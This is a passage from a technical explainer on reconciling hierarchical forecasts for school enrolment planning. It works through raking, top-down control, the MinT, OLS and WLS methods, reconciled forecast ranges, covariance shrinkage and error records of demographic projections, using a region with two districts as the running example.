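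The first step scales the rows. A's two figures both get the factor 585/600 and B's get 415/410. The districts are now right, but the table has 495.3 infants and 504.7 juniors. The second step scales the columns, multiplying the infants by 470/495.3 and the juniors by 530/504.7. That fixes the age bands and leaves A with 585.7 pupils, so the third step scales the rows again:

| Step | A infants | A juniors | B infants | B juniors | Largest remaining miss |
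|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's pupils | 290.0 | 310.0 | 210.0 | 200.0 | 30.0 |
| 1. Scale the districts | 282.8 | 302.3 | 212.6 | 202.4 | 25.3 |
| 2. Scale the age bands | 268.3 | 317.4 | 201.7 | 212.6 | 0.7 |
| 3. Scale the districts | 268.0 | 317.0 | 202.0 | 213.0 | 0.02 |

The rounded cells are 268, 317, 202 and 213, and their sums match all four totals. Leddy's tables have 34 age and sex groups for each area, and they converge within four rounds of row and column scaling.

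Raking needs two sets of totals with the same sum, here 1,000. If the district totals summed to 1,060 and the age-band totals to 1,000, the table would alternate between the two sums forever. Raking also preserves the starting table's relative differences in age mix between districts. A began with 0.94 infants for each junior and B with 1.05, so the ratio in A was 0.89 times the ratio in B, and it still is after raking. If young families are moving to the new estate in B, raking from this year's table will miss the change in B's age mix. A cell that starts at zero will stay at zero, because every step is a multiplication.

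### Should the total be fixed?

The main argument for fixing the total is that larger populations are easier to forecast. When a family moves between districts in the same region, both district figures change but the regional figure does not. Local errors in opposite directions also cancel. ONS (2025) warns in its bulletin on the English local projections that uncertainty grows with the length of the projection, particularly for small areas and detailed age and sex groups. Forecasts of national totals can be very accurate. For example, NCES reports average errors in projected US public school enrolment of 0.3% one year ahead, 1.1% at five years and 2.5% at ten.

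A large total can still be hard to forecast accurately. The NCES forecasts for private schools up to grade 8, also a national total, had errors of 3.9% one year ahead and 19.2% ten years ahead. A planner who wants to hold a total fixed should check its past errors first.

The other argument is consistency: district plans based on controlled forecasts add up to the regional budget, which avoids the unfunded classrooms described earlier.

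However, a fixed total cannot reflect new local information. Suppose B's planners see new building permits and raise their forecast from 440 to 460 pupils, while A's forecast and the regional total of 1,000 stay the same. Controlling now gives B 425.9 pupils and A 574.1. B's figure rises by about 11 pupils instead of 20, and A's falls by the same amount even though there is no new information about A.

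In *ONS 2022-based Subnational Projections*, a critique for the Greater London Authority, Corr (2025) argues that controlling distorts the official projections for London. The national migration assumptions are based on a much longer period than the five years of data used for most local trends, so scaling local figures to match them can change a local trend abruptly. In the 2022-based projections, the scaling raised international arrivals by the same proportion everywhere, which added the most people to places with large student populations. Many students later leave for other parts of the country, but the scaling didn't directly raise those departures.

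Corr ran a similar model with and without the national constraint. For the borough of Camden, the version closest to the official method gave 50,000 more residents by 2047 than an unconstrained baseline. Part of that difference comes from a separate problem with past migration estimates, which the baseline also corrects. In Ealing the two effects worked in opposite directions, and the difference was under 10,000. Corr's runs show that the constraint can have a large effect on the forecast for a single area, but measuring how often it makes local forecasts more or less accurate would require comparisons with later counts. One remedy he proposes is to keep the constraint but change the total, with ONS producing national variants that assume migration closer to recent levels.

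A dataset that ONS released in August 2026 is a simpler kind of top-down projection. It starts from local population estimates for mid-2025 and applies the national change for each age and sex to every local authority, up to 2050. ONS recommends it for rough analysis that needs an up-to-date starting point, but advises against using it for areas that differ from the national pattern or for firm long-term spending decisions.

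### Intensive-care beds in Italy, 2020

In the first wave of COVID-19, Italian planners needed forecasts of intensive-care patients for the country and for each region, since the regions run the health service. Gitto, Di Mauro and colleagues produced these forecasts top-down with forecast shares in *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* (2021). They chose this method because regional admissions were noisy and hard to model, and because earlier research had found that bottom-up forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens. They did not compare the results with bottom-up or unadjusted regional forecasts.

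Their model predicts each day's net increase in patients from the number already in intensive care and the date. They fitted it to 22 to 28 days of data and forecast 14 days ahead, with an average error of 7.6% for Italy as a whole. The error varied widely between regions. For forecasts made on 20 March, it averaged 2% over the 14 days in Lombardy, the worst-hit region, and 94% in Veneto.

A top-down split can hide errors, as the figures for the last day, 3 April, show. Italy had 4,068 patients against a forecast of 4,773, Veneto had 335 against 1,008, and Lombardy had 1,381 against 1,300. Lombardy's forecast was close because the national total was too high and Lombardy's share of it was too low. With a perfect national forecast, the same shares would have given Lombardy only 1,108 patients, and Veneto would still have been far too high at 859.

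Gitto and colleagues then turned the forecasts into a plan for beds, assuming 85% occupancy. The plan's total of 8,466 beds was almost the same as the 8,490 that Italy provided at the peak of the crisis, but it distributed them differently. Lombardy would have had 114 spare beds for COVID-19 patients on 3 April instead of a shortage of 513. The total shortage across regions would have fallen from 529 beds to 258, although nine regions would have been short instead of two. Veneto would have had 824 more beds than it needed. Carrying out such a plan would have required central control over beds, but the Italian system gives that control to the regions.

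## Optimal reconciliation

Controlling splits the 60-pupil gap between the districts by size. MinT, the minimum-trace method of Wickramasuriya and colleagues, instead divides the gap among all three forecasts according to how far off each one tends to be. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) calls MinT the current state of the art for reconciling point forecasts, which give a single number.

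Suppose past forecasts and outcomes show that the errors have a variance (average squared error) of 600 for the region, 900 for district A and 300 for district B. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 24, 30 and 17 pupils. Suppose also that the three errors are independent and that each averages zero, so no forecast tends to be too high or too low.

### The problem and its solution

Under the condition $GS=I$, reconciliation leaves numbers that already add up unchanged. Next year's outcomes $y$ will add up, so $SGy=y$. Subtracting the reconciled forecasts $\tilde y=SG\hat y$ gives

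$$
y-\tilde y = SG\,(y-\hat y).
$$

Each reconciled error is therefore a fixed mixture of the base errors. If $W$ is the covariance matrix of the base errors, with the variances on its diagonal, the covariance matrix of the reconciled errors is $SGWG'S'$. (A dash after a matrix means that its rows and columns have changed places.) The diagonal of this new matrix holds the error variance of every reconciled series, and the sum of a diagonal is the matrix's trace. MinT finds the $G$ that makes the trace as small as possible while keeping unbiased forecasts unbiased:

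$$
\min_G\ \operatorname{tr}(SGWG'S')\quad\text{subject to } GS=I .
$$

The solution is

$$
G=(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}.
$$

Ando and Narita (2022), in *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*, derive the minimum trace solution in a few lines with Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint. At the minimum, $2S'SGW=\Lambda S'$, where $\Lambda$ is a matrix of multipliers. Solving for $G$ gives $G=MS'W^{-1}$ for some square matrix $M$. The condition $GS=I$ then requires $M=(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}$.

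With the variances 600, 900 and 300 on the diagonal of $W$ and zeros elsewhere, the formula gives

$$
G=\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac16&-\tfrac16&\tfrac56\end{bmatrix}.
$$

District A's new forecast is half of 1,000 plus half of 620 minus half of 440, which is 590. District B's is a sixth of 1,000 minus a sixth of 620 plus five sixths of 440, which is 430. The region's new forecast is their sum, 1,020.

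Ando and Narita prove that giving some series more weight in the sum of error variances that MinT minimises does not change the solution. MinT already gives each series the smallest error variance possible under the unbiasedness condition. A planner who cares most about the regional forecast, because it sets the budget, therefore cannot improve it under that condition by accepting less accurate district forecasts. Ando and Narita consider the same question for a country's GDP, which usually attracts more attention than its components.

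MinT is optimal only among linear adjustments that satisfy $GS=I$, and its optimality assumes that $W$ is correct and the base forecasts are unbiased. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the usual unbiasedness assumption is very strong. It requires that nothing in the past of any series in the hierarchy helps to predict the error of any base forecast. Forecasts that each use only the past of their own series meet this requirement only if no series helps to predict another, which is very unlikely in real data.

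When one forecast is biased, MinT spreads the bias to the others. Suppose the demographers' migration assumption makes the regional forecast 30 pupils too low on average. With the matrix above, the reconciled regional forecast is still 20 too low on average, and the previously unbiased district forecasts become 15 too low for A and 5 too low for B.

Forecasters can remedy this by correcting the bias first or by dropping the condition $GS=I$. Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, proves that a version without the condition has an average squared error no larger than MinT's for every series. However, it requires forecasters to estimate more from past data. In the example, $G$ has six entries, and the condition leaves only two of them free.

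### Sharing out the gap

A second form of the solution is easier to read. Count each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Since the outcomes add up, the gap is A's error plus B's error minus the region's error. When the errors are independent, its variance is the sum of theirs, 900 + 300 + 600 = 1,800, and each forecast's share of the gap is its own variance divided by 1,800:

| | Base forecast | Error variance | Share of the gap | Reconciled forecast | New error variance |
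|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 1,000 | 600 | 600/1,800 = 1/3 | 1,020 | 400 |
| District A | 620 | 900 | 900/1,800 = 1/2 | 590 | 450 |
| District B | 440 | 300 | 300/1,800 = 1/6 | 430 | 250 |

The regional forecast goes up by 20 pupils, and the district forecasts come down by 30 and 10. District A's forecast changes by half the gap because it accounts for half of the gap's variance.

The shares determine the new variances. A's reconciled error is half its original error, plus half the region's error, minus half of B's. Halving an error divides its variance by four, so A's new variance is (900 + 600 + 300)/4 = 450. The sum of the three series' variances falls from 1,800 to 1,100.

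A planner who cared only about A would choose a one-half share of the gap, one who cared only about B would choose one sixth, and one who cared only about the region would choose one third. These shares add up to the whole gap, so one adjustment suits all three planners and there is no conflict between the series.

When the errors are correlated, a forecast's share of the gap is the covariance of its error with the gap, divided by the gap's variance. If the two district errors have a covariance of 300, the gap's variance rises to 2,400. A's share stays at a half, B's rises from a sixth to a quarter and the region's falls from a third to a quarter. The forecasts become 1,015 for the region, 590 for A and 425 for B. The region's forecast changes less because the gap is now more likely to come from the districts.

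For any hierarchy, the formula is

$$
\tilde y=\hat y-WC'(CWC')^{-1}C\hat y .
$$

The matrix $C$ has one row for each sum, and $C\hat y$ is the list of gaps. In the example, $C$ is the single row $(-1,\ 1,\ 1)$. The grouped hierarchy with districts and age bands has five sums, and the inverse in the middle accounts for the overlap between the five gaps, so that one bad forecast does not count several times. Byron used a constrained approach of this kind for national accounts in 1978. The constrained approach gives the same result as the formula with $G$ but is typically faster, so Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues make it the default in their software (*Forecast Reconciliation in R*, 2026).

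An error that affects the district and regional forecasts equally has no effect on the shares. If an employer in district B closes without warning and families leave, the forecasts for B and for the region are too high by the same number, so the gap doesn't change. Such shocks raise the variances of both forecasts and the covariance between them, but these increases cancel out in the formula.

Wickramasuriya uses this cancellation to connect MinT to the earlier theory of Hyndman and colleagues, which relied on the covariance matrix of the incoherence errors. That matrix differs from $W$ only by a term from shocks that add up across the hierarchy, so both matrices give the same $G$.

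### Projection onto the forecasts that add up

The three forecasts can be plotted as one point in three-dimensional space, with an axis for the region and one for each district. The points at which the region equals A plus B form a plane. Next year's outcome will lie on this plane, but the base forecast (1,000, 620, 440) does not. Any method that satisfies $GS=I$ is a projection, which means it moves points onto the plane in a fixed direction and leaves points already on it unchanged. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) shows that a linear adjustment keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased if and only if it is a projection onto the whole plane.

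The methods differ in the direction they move the forecasts to reach the plane on which A and B sum to the region. Bottom-up forecasting changes only the regional forecast, moving parallel to the region's axis to (1,060, 620, 440). OLS gives every series an equal weight and moves at right angles to the plane, which is the shortest distance and changes each forecast by 20. MinT moves at a slant, taking three pupils off A and adding two to the region for every pupil it takes off B. Top-down forecasting with fixed shares moves every point to the line on the plane where A has a fixed percentage of the region, so it can change forecasts that already add up.

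MinT's route is the shortest one when each change is measured against the typical error of the forecast concerned. Taking 30 pupils off A counts as one typical error, while taking 30 off B would count as 1.7. In these units, the squared length of MinT's move is

$$
\frac{20^2}{600}+\frac{30^2}{900}+\frac{10^2}{300}=2,
$$

and the corresponding figure for OLS is 2.44.

Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view with new insights on bias correction*, use this picture to prove the earlier guarantee that moving to the nearest point never increases the error, provided both are measured with the same distance. For OLS, the error is the ordinary sum of squares, which falls by 60²/3 = 1,200 in the example, whatever the outcome.

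MinT has the same guarantee only when squared errors are weighted by the inverse of the error covariance matrix it uses. In a particular year, it can increase the unweighted sum of squared errors. Suppose that next year A has 620 pupils and B has 380. The base forecast for B is then 60 too high and the other two are exactly right, so the sum of squared errors is 3,600. MinT's forecasts miss by 20, 30 and 50, which gives 3,800. OLS gives 2,400.

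Such years must be uncommon if $W$ is right, because in them B's forecast misses by three and a half times its typical error. Over many years, MinT does better. Wickramasuriya proves that MinT's average total squared error is no larger than that of OLS, which is no larger than that of the base forecasts. Wickramasuriya also proves that MinT's average error for each series is no larger than that of OLS or the base forecasts.

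### OLS and WLS

$W$ is often unknown, so several simpler methods use the same formula with an assumed or partly estimated matrix in its place. Only the relative sizes of the entries matter for the forecasts, since doubling every entry leaves the shares unchanged.

Ordinary least squares (OLS) assumes that all errors are independent and equally large. Hyndman and colleagues proposed it for cases with no record of past errors. In the example, the reconciled forecasts are 1,020, 600 and 420.

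The assumption becomes less plausible as the series differ more in size. In a region with 19 districts, OLS changes each of the 20 forecasts by a twentieth of the gap. If the district forecasts summed to 600 pupils more than the regional forecast, OLS would take 30 off a district with 5,000 pupils and 30 off a district with 50. It would raise the regional forecast by only 30, leaving the total almost unchanged.

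WLS (weighted least squares) also ignores correlations between errors but allows their variances to differ. One version is structural scaling, applied here to districts instead of months or quarters. It assumes that the region's error variance is twice that of each district, so the region's forecast moves by half of the gap and each district's by a quarter. The reconciled forecasts are 1,030 for the region and 605 and 425 for the districts.

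Structural scaling makes sense if every forecast comes from the same kind of algorithm and the bottom series are of similar size. As *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* notes, it assumes equal error variances for all the bottom series. It also assumes that the regional forecast is no better than the sum of the district forecasts. In the example, that sum has an error variance of 900 + 300 = 1,200, twice the demographers' 600. Structural scaling therefore does not account for the accuracy the demographers gain from the births register.

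The other common version of WLS estimates each series' variance from its own past errors. In the example it is identical to MinT because the errors are independent, so $W$ contains only variances.

The next table shows how each method would perform if the true variances were 600, 900 and 300. The row for controlling treats the shares of 58.5% and 41.5% as fixed.

| Method | Region, A, B | Error variances | Total |
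|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1,000, 620, 440 | 600, 900, 300 | 1,800 |
| Bottom-up | 1,060, 620, 440 | 1,200, 900, 300 | 2,400 |
| Controlling | 1,000, 585, 415 | 600, 463, 361 | 1,424 |
| WLS by number of parts | 1,030, 605, 425 | 450, 562.5, 262.5 | 1,275 |
| OLS | 1,020, 600, 420 | 400, 500, 300 | 1,200 |
| MinT | 1,020, 590, 430 | 400, 450, 250 | 1,100 |

Even roughly guessed weights achieve most of the improvement, because they move all three forecasts in the right direction. OLS beats structural scaling here partly by luck, because the region's correct share is exactly a third. Controlling makes B's forecast worse. B is a fairly large district with a reliable forecast, and controlling cuts that forecast by 25 pupils when it should cut it by 10.

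OLS can damage a good forecast in the same way. Here it leaves B's error variance at 300, so it does not improve B's forecast. If B's error variance had started at 100, OLS would have raised it to 211, because it would still have added a third of the gap to B's forecast, and the gap contains the large errors from A and the region.

### Reconciliation as an average of forecasts

Each district has a direct and an indirect forecast. District A's direct forecast is 620, and its indirect forecast is the region's forecast minus B's, 1,000 − 440 = 560. The indirect forecast contains the errors of both the region's and B's forecasts, so its variance is 600 + 300 = 900, the same as the direct forecast's. Because the two forecasts are independent and equally reliable, MinT weights them equally and produces their average, 590.

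B's direct forecast of 440 has a variance of 300. Its indirect forecast, 1,000 − 620 = 380, has a variance of 600 + 900 = 1,500, five times as large. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its variance gives the direct forecast five sixths of the weight and the indirect forecast one sixth, for an average of 430. For the region, the same method gives two thirds of the weight to the direct forecast of 1,000 and one third to the districts' sum of 1,060, for an average of 1,020.

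OLS also averages direct and indirect forecasts, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, but with weights that depend only on the structure of the hierarchy. In this example, it always gives two thirds of the weight to the direct forecast and one third to the indirect one, even if one of them has been very inaccurate for years.

Forecasters have combined several forecasts of the same quantity for decades. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to choose the weights that minimise the error variance of the average. If $V$ is the covariance matrix of the competing forecasts' errors and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, the weights are

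$$
w=\frac{V^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'V^{-1}\mathbf 1}.
$$

With independent errors, this reduces to weighting by one over the variance.

Li and colleagues prove that MinT is exactly this calculation, carried out once for each bottom series. The state with two regions from the middle-out example shows what they do when the hierarchy has more levels. If the state office's forecast of 2,500 pupils now counts too, district A has four candidate forecasts:

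| Candidate for district A | Calculation | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Its own forecast | 620 | 620 |
| Its region minus B | 1,000 − 440 | 560 |
| The state minus the other three districts | 2,500 − 440 − 900 − 600 | 560 |
| The state minus the other region and B | 2,500 − 1,400 − 440 | 660 |

A has four candidates, one for the direct forecast and one for each of the three sums. Li and colleagues show that any other way of calculating A from the seven forecasts is a mixture of these four. They then prove that every linear method satisfying $GS=I$ amounts to choosing weights that add up to one for each bottom series' candidates.

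In the last step of the proof, Li and colleagues prove that minimising the total error of the whole hierarchy does not tie A's best weights to B's, even though the errors of both districts enter the regional total. A computer can therefore solve a small problem for each bottom series separately, and each solution is the Bates–Granger formula. Simple inverse-variance weights would be wrong here because three of A's four candidates contain B's forecast and so share its error. The matrix $V$ accounts for that overlap.

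The combination view makes the adjustments easier to explain. Li and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose forecast for bottled water in one shop changes because of forecasts for unrelated products elsewhere. If a head teacher in district A asks why the forecast fell by 30 pupils, a forecaster can explain that subtracting B's 440 pupils from the regional forecast leaves only 560 for A, and that estimates made this way have been as reliable in the past as A's own forecasts.

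MinT's weights add up to one, so the method does not discount the forecasts as a group. *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* (Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, 2024) describes this as a weakness. If the demographers and the algorithm both miss a coming fall in pupil numbers, no weights of this kind will correct for it. The paper's method starts instead from a cautious model of the series' long-run behaviour and lets the other forecasts change it only as far as their accuracy on new data justifies.

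Li and colleagues tested their approach on two Australian datasets, using ARIMA for the base forecasts. The first covers daily electricity generation by energy source over a year, with 15 bottom series and 8 sums. The second covers monthly unemployment from 2010 to 2023 by state and length of job search, with 48 bottom series and 15 sums. They kept the last fifth of each dataset for testing and forecast up to seven days ahead for electricity and twelve months ahead for unemployment.

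They also used the combination view to design variants that pull the weights towards a simple average, estimate $W$ by assuming that one common factor explains most of the relationships between errors, or do both. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) relative to the unadjusted forecasts. A minus sign means that the error grew.

| Method | Electricity, all series | Electricity, total | Unemployment, all series | Unemployment, total |
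|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −4.7 | −28.8 | −27.1 | −70.7 |
| OLS | 1.6 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −10.5 |
| MinT, with estimated covariances pulled towards zero | 4.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −28.8 |
| Best new variant | 4.4 | 0.8 | 10.1 | −10.8 |

The new variants barely improved on MinT on the electricity data. On the unemployment data, MinT was much worse than OLS, and every method made the forecast of total unemployment less accurate. In theory MinT cannot make the forecast of any series less accurate on average, so the 29% larger error in the total means that either the estimate of $W$ was poor or the base forecasts were biased. The new variants did better, but Li and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings on each dataset, and the best of 20 on the test data will look somewhat better than it would on fresh data.

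The unemployment result suggests that a planner who combines a reliable demographic total with many weaker forecasts can make the total less accurate if the weights are wrong.

### Ranges that add up

Planners often need a range as well as a number, for example to decide how many spare classrooms to keep. The matrices that reconcile the forecasts also reconcile their uncertainty. If the base errors are normal (they follow the bell curve), the reconciled errors are normal too, with covariance matrix $SGWG'S'$. In the example, with the series in the order region, A, B, this is

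$$
\begin{bmatrix}400&300&100\\300&450&-150\\100&-150&250\end{bmatrix}.
$$

The top row is the sum of the other two, as it must be if the region is the sum of the districts. A 95% range extends 1.96 typical errors to each side of the forecast:

| | Forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 1,020 | 981 to 1,059 |
| District A | 590 | 548 to 632 |
| District B | 430 | 399 to 461 |

The ends of the districts' ranges do not sum to the ends of the region's range, and they should not. The lower ends for A and B sum to 947, well below the region's 981. For the region to have 947 pupils, both districts would have to come in very low in the same year. That is unlikely because the covariance is −150, so after reconciliation, if A's forecast is too high, B's tends to be too low. In every outcome the joint distribution describes, however, the pupils in A and B sum to the region's pupils.

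Errors are often not normal, especially in small districts, where the number of pupils cannot fall below zero and one new housing estate can cause a large error. Forecasters can then simulate the ranges by drawing values for all three series from the base forecasts' distribution, reconciling them with the same $G$ that they use for the point forecasts, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose one draw is 985 for the region, 640 for A and 450 for B. The districts add up to 105 more than the region, so reconciliation raises the region by 35 to 1,020 and lowers A by 52.5 to 587.5 and B by 17.5 to 432.5. The middle 95% of the reconciled values for each series is its range. The draws have to reproduce the relationships between the errors. If the two districts' errors move together and the simulation draws them separately, the ranges will be wrong even though every reconciled draw adds up.

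Another approach is to condition the base distribution on coherence, keeping only the possible futures in which the forecasts already add up. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* that conditioning and MinT give the same answer when the errors are normal. For other distributions the two can differ, and conditioning generally requires simulation.

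Multiplying $W$ by four leaves the reconciled point forecasts unchanged but doubles the width of every forecast range. OLS and structural scaling specify only the relative sizes of the errors, so a planner who uses them can reconcile the forecasts but still needs estimates of the actual error variances to calculate ranges.

Treating an estimated $W$ as exact also tends to make the forecast ranges too narrow. MinT always reduces the variance of the forecasts, which is correct if $W$ is known exactly. But forecasters estimate $W$ from a limited record, and Carrara and colleagues show that ignoring the error in this estimate understates the uncertainty.

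Another weakness of the normal formula is that the width of its ranges does not depend on the size of the gap. With the variances in the example, the typical gap is about 42 pupils, so a gap of 60 is unremarkable. With a gap of 200, the formula would still give the region a range 78 pupils wide, even though a gap that large would suggest that at least one forecast is much less accurate than its record implies, or that the region and the districts are counting different pupils.

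Carrara and colleagues address both problems by treating $W$ as uncertain. They start from a rough estimate of $W$, based on the errors of simple forecasts such as repeating the last value, and update it with the base forecasts' past errors. The reconciled forecasts then follow a t-distribution, which resembles the bell curve but has fatter tails, and the ranges widen as the gap grows. In one-step-ahead forecasts on three tourism datasets, the method's point forecasts were about as accurate as MinT's, and its ranges were consistently better.

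## Estimating how far to trust each forecast

The example took its error variances of 600, 900 and 300 from an imagined record of past forecasts. A real planner has to estimate the variances, along with the covariances. A hierarchy of $n$ series has $n$ variances and $n(n-1)/2$ covariances, so the region and its two districts need 6 estimates, but 100 series need 5,050. Twenty years of annual forecasts for 100 series supply only 2,000 errors from which to estimate them.

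### From past errors to W

The direct estimate of $W$ is the *sample covariance matrix*. If $e_t$ is the list of errors that the forecasters made for year $t$, one for each series, then

$$
\hat W_{\text{sample}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,e_t' .
$$

The sample covariance matrix reflects everything in the record of past errors, including the noise. With ten years of errors, two series whose errors are unrelated will still show a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty. If all 4,950 pairs among 100 series were unrelated, about 250 of them would look strongly related, and MinT would adjust forecasts based on those chance correlations. When there are fewer years than series, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula for $G$ cannot be used.

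*Shrinkage* is the usual compromise. It keeps the estimated variances and pulls every covariance towards zero by the same proportion:

$$
\hat W=\lambda\,\hat D+(1-\lambda)\,\hat W_{\text{sample}} .
$$

Here $\hat D$ has the sample variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Forecasters usually set $\lambda$ with a formula that Schäfer and Strimmer published in 2005:

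$$
\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(r_{ij})}{\sum_{i\neq j}r_{ij}^2},
$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the sample correlation between the errors of series $i$ and $j$. The top line measures how noisy the correlations are and the bottom line how large they are. If each has a standard error of 0.3 and the average squared correlation is 0.15, then $\lambda$ = 0.09/0.15 = 0.6. A sample covariance of 300 between the errors for districts A and B shrinks to 120, and the reconciled forecasts are 1,018 for the region, 590 for A and 428 for B. Using the full covariance would give 1,015, 590 and 425, and ignoring it would give 1,020, 590 and 430.

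*Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard choices on simulated hierarchies of different sizes. Each series had 180 past observations, and ARIMA produced the base forecasts for up to 12 steps ahead. The last two columns show the percentage by which each choice reduced the typical error, with a minus sign where the error grew.

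| Choice of W | Numbers to estimate for 100 series | 13 series | 61 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (OLS) | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Number of parts (structural scaling) | 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Variances only | 100 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Sample covariance | 5,050 | 0.5 | −5.6 |
| Shrinkage | 5,050, plus λ | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The sample covariance failed in the larger hierarchy even with 180 observations, far more than any planner with annual data will have. Adding shrunken covariances to the variances gained only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, so using variances alone is a sensible starting point for a planner with a short record. However, real errors may be more strongly related than the simulated ones. District forecasts that all miss the same small entering class will be wrong in the same direction, and shrinking the covariances towards zero removes part of that pattern. The common-factor estimate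 that Li and colleagues tried can keep more of it.

Forecasters usually estimate $W$ from one-step-ahead errors, even when the forecast runs further. Carrara and colleagues note that there is no standard method for longer horizons. A common assumption is that all variances and covariances grow in the same proportion, which leaves the weights unchanged. That is doubtful when demographers forecast the region and an algorithm forecasts the districts. The demographers know how many children will start school over the next few years, so their errors may grow slowly while those of an algorithm that extends past trends grow fast. If the region's variance has tripled four years ahead, to 1,800, and the districts' variances have grown ninefold, to 8,100 and 2,700, the region's share of the gap falls from a third to a seventh.

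Wang and colleagues tested reconciliation on monthly Australian tourism data, using exponential smoothing forecasts and shrinkage based on one-month-ahead errors. Reconciliation cut the error of the national forecast by 6.3% one month ahead but raised it by 7.1% over horizons of one to twelve months. A planner who needs forecasts for several years should therefore estimate the variances separately for each horizon.

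### Why an algorithm's residuals are too small

Forecasters usually estimate $W$ from the *in-sample residuals* that forecasting software supplies. These are the differences between the past values used to fit a model and the values the fitted model gives for the same dates. They make the algorithm look more accurate than it is.

The two districts are an extreme case of this. A straight line exactly fits A's enrolments of 560, 580 and 600, and another fits B's 350, 380 and 410. All the residuals are zero, so the estimated variances are zero too. MinT would then attribute the whole gap to error in the demographers' forecast and raise the region's forecast to 1,060.

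Longer records reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose that a district's enrolment follows a straight line plus random variation, and that a forecaster fits a line to ten years of data. The average squared residual will be 0.8 times the variance of the random variation, because the fitted line absorbs some of it. The average squared error of next year's forecast will be 1.47 times that variance, because the line's position and slope are themselves estimates. The residuals understate the forecast's error variance by a factor of about 1.8. If the planner divides the districts' variances of 900 and 300 by this factor but leaves the region's at 600, the region's share of the gap rises from 33% to 48% and its forecast from 1,020 to 1,029. This is the favourable case, in which the line is the right model. Residuals from years of steady growth don't show how large the error will be at a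 turning point.

The remedy is a *rolling-origin* test. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the model only to the data available then, forecasts the required number of years ahead and records the error. The forecaster then moves the date forward and repeats the process. These errors can be compared with those of published demographic forecasts, which were also made without later data.

### Error records for demographic forecasts

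A cohort-component forecast has no residuals, because it isn't fitted to past totals. The nearest equivalent is the errors of its past *vintages* (dated releases), which a planner can calculate by comparing them with the actual totals. There are usually few vintages. An office that publishes every second year produces five in a decade, and a variance estimated from five errors has a standard error of about 63% of the true variance. A variance estimate of 600 would be compatible with a true value of 300 or 1,000.

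Published studies of similar forecasts can fill the gap. *An Evaluation of Population Projections by Age* (Smith and Tayman, 2003) compared US Census Bureau projections with later censuses. The table shows the percentage errors, at the next census, of the first set of projections published after each census from 1950 to 1990. A minus sign means the projection was too low, and the last column averages the errors regardless of sign.

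| Age group | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | −14.2 | 36.1 | 22.4 | 4.6 | −1.4 | 15.7 |
| 5 to 14 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −2.7 | 1.4 |
| 45 to 54 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.6 | −1.7 | 1.4 |
| 65 and over | −5.6 | −0.4 | −6.4 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 2.9 |
| Total | −1.7 | 3.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −2.3 | 1.6 |

A single error figure for the demographic forecast would be misleading. Most of the children aged 5 to 14 were already alive when the Bureau published each projection, so the errors for them are about a tenth of those for the under-fives. This advantage disappears once the forecast depends on future births. The projection published in 1962 was 2.4% too high for ages 5 to 14 in 1970, but 44.1% too high in 1980. The small error for the under-fives in 2000 reflects two decades of stable fertility, as Smith and Tayman point out, so it may not recur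 when birth rates change again.

Forecast accuracy depends as much on population size as on age. In *Methods for Small Area Population Forecasts*, Wilson, Grossman and colleagues (2021) review 84 publications and report that errors grow as the population gets smaller, rapidly so below about 10,000 people. Smith and Tayman cite a study of census tracts (neighbourhoods) in Florida in which ten-year projections missed the total population by 18% on average and individual age groups by 20 to 29%. A region with 1,250 children of primary age probably has between 15,000 and 20,000 residents, so a national error record would greatly overstate the accuracy of its forecast. Wilson and colleagues also found that studies use different error measures and horizons, which makes their results hard to pool, so a planner should look for a study that matches the forecast in size, age group and horizon.

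Most studies publish the average absolute error, but $W$ requires a variance. If errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average absolute error. For example, an average absolute error of 2% on 1,000 pupils is 20 pupils, which gives a standard deviation of 25 and a variance of 625.

### Probabilistic projections and expert judgement

Some demographic forecasts come with a range, which a planner can convert to a typical error in the same way. If errors follow the bell curve, a 95% range is 3.92 typical errors wide. The United Nations has published probabilistic projections for all countries since 2015. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (Liu and Raftery, 2018) explains that UN statisticians simulate many paths of fertility and life expectancy and run each through the cohort-component method. The UN's 2017 edition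 projected a world population of 11.2 billion in 2100, with a 95% range of 9.5 to 13.2 billion, which implies a typical error of about 0.9 billion, or 8%. The simulated paths could also supply the covariances between age groups, which can't be derived from a published range.

Such ranges can be too narrow. The UN method treats estimates of past fertility as exact, although about 120 of the world's 200 or so countries lack a long-established, high-quality register of births and deaths. Liu and Raftery checked the method against later fertility rates and found that its ranges contained the actual rate somewhat less often than they should. When they allowed for errors in the past estimates, the ranges contained close to the stated share of outcomes and became wider for countries that rely on surveys. A planner who used the original ranges would trust those countries' forecasts too much.

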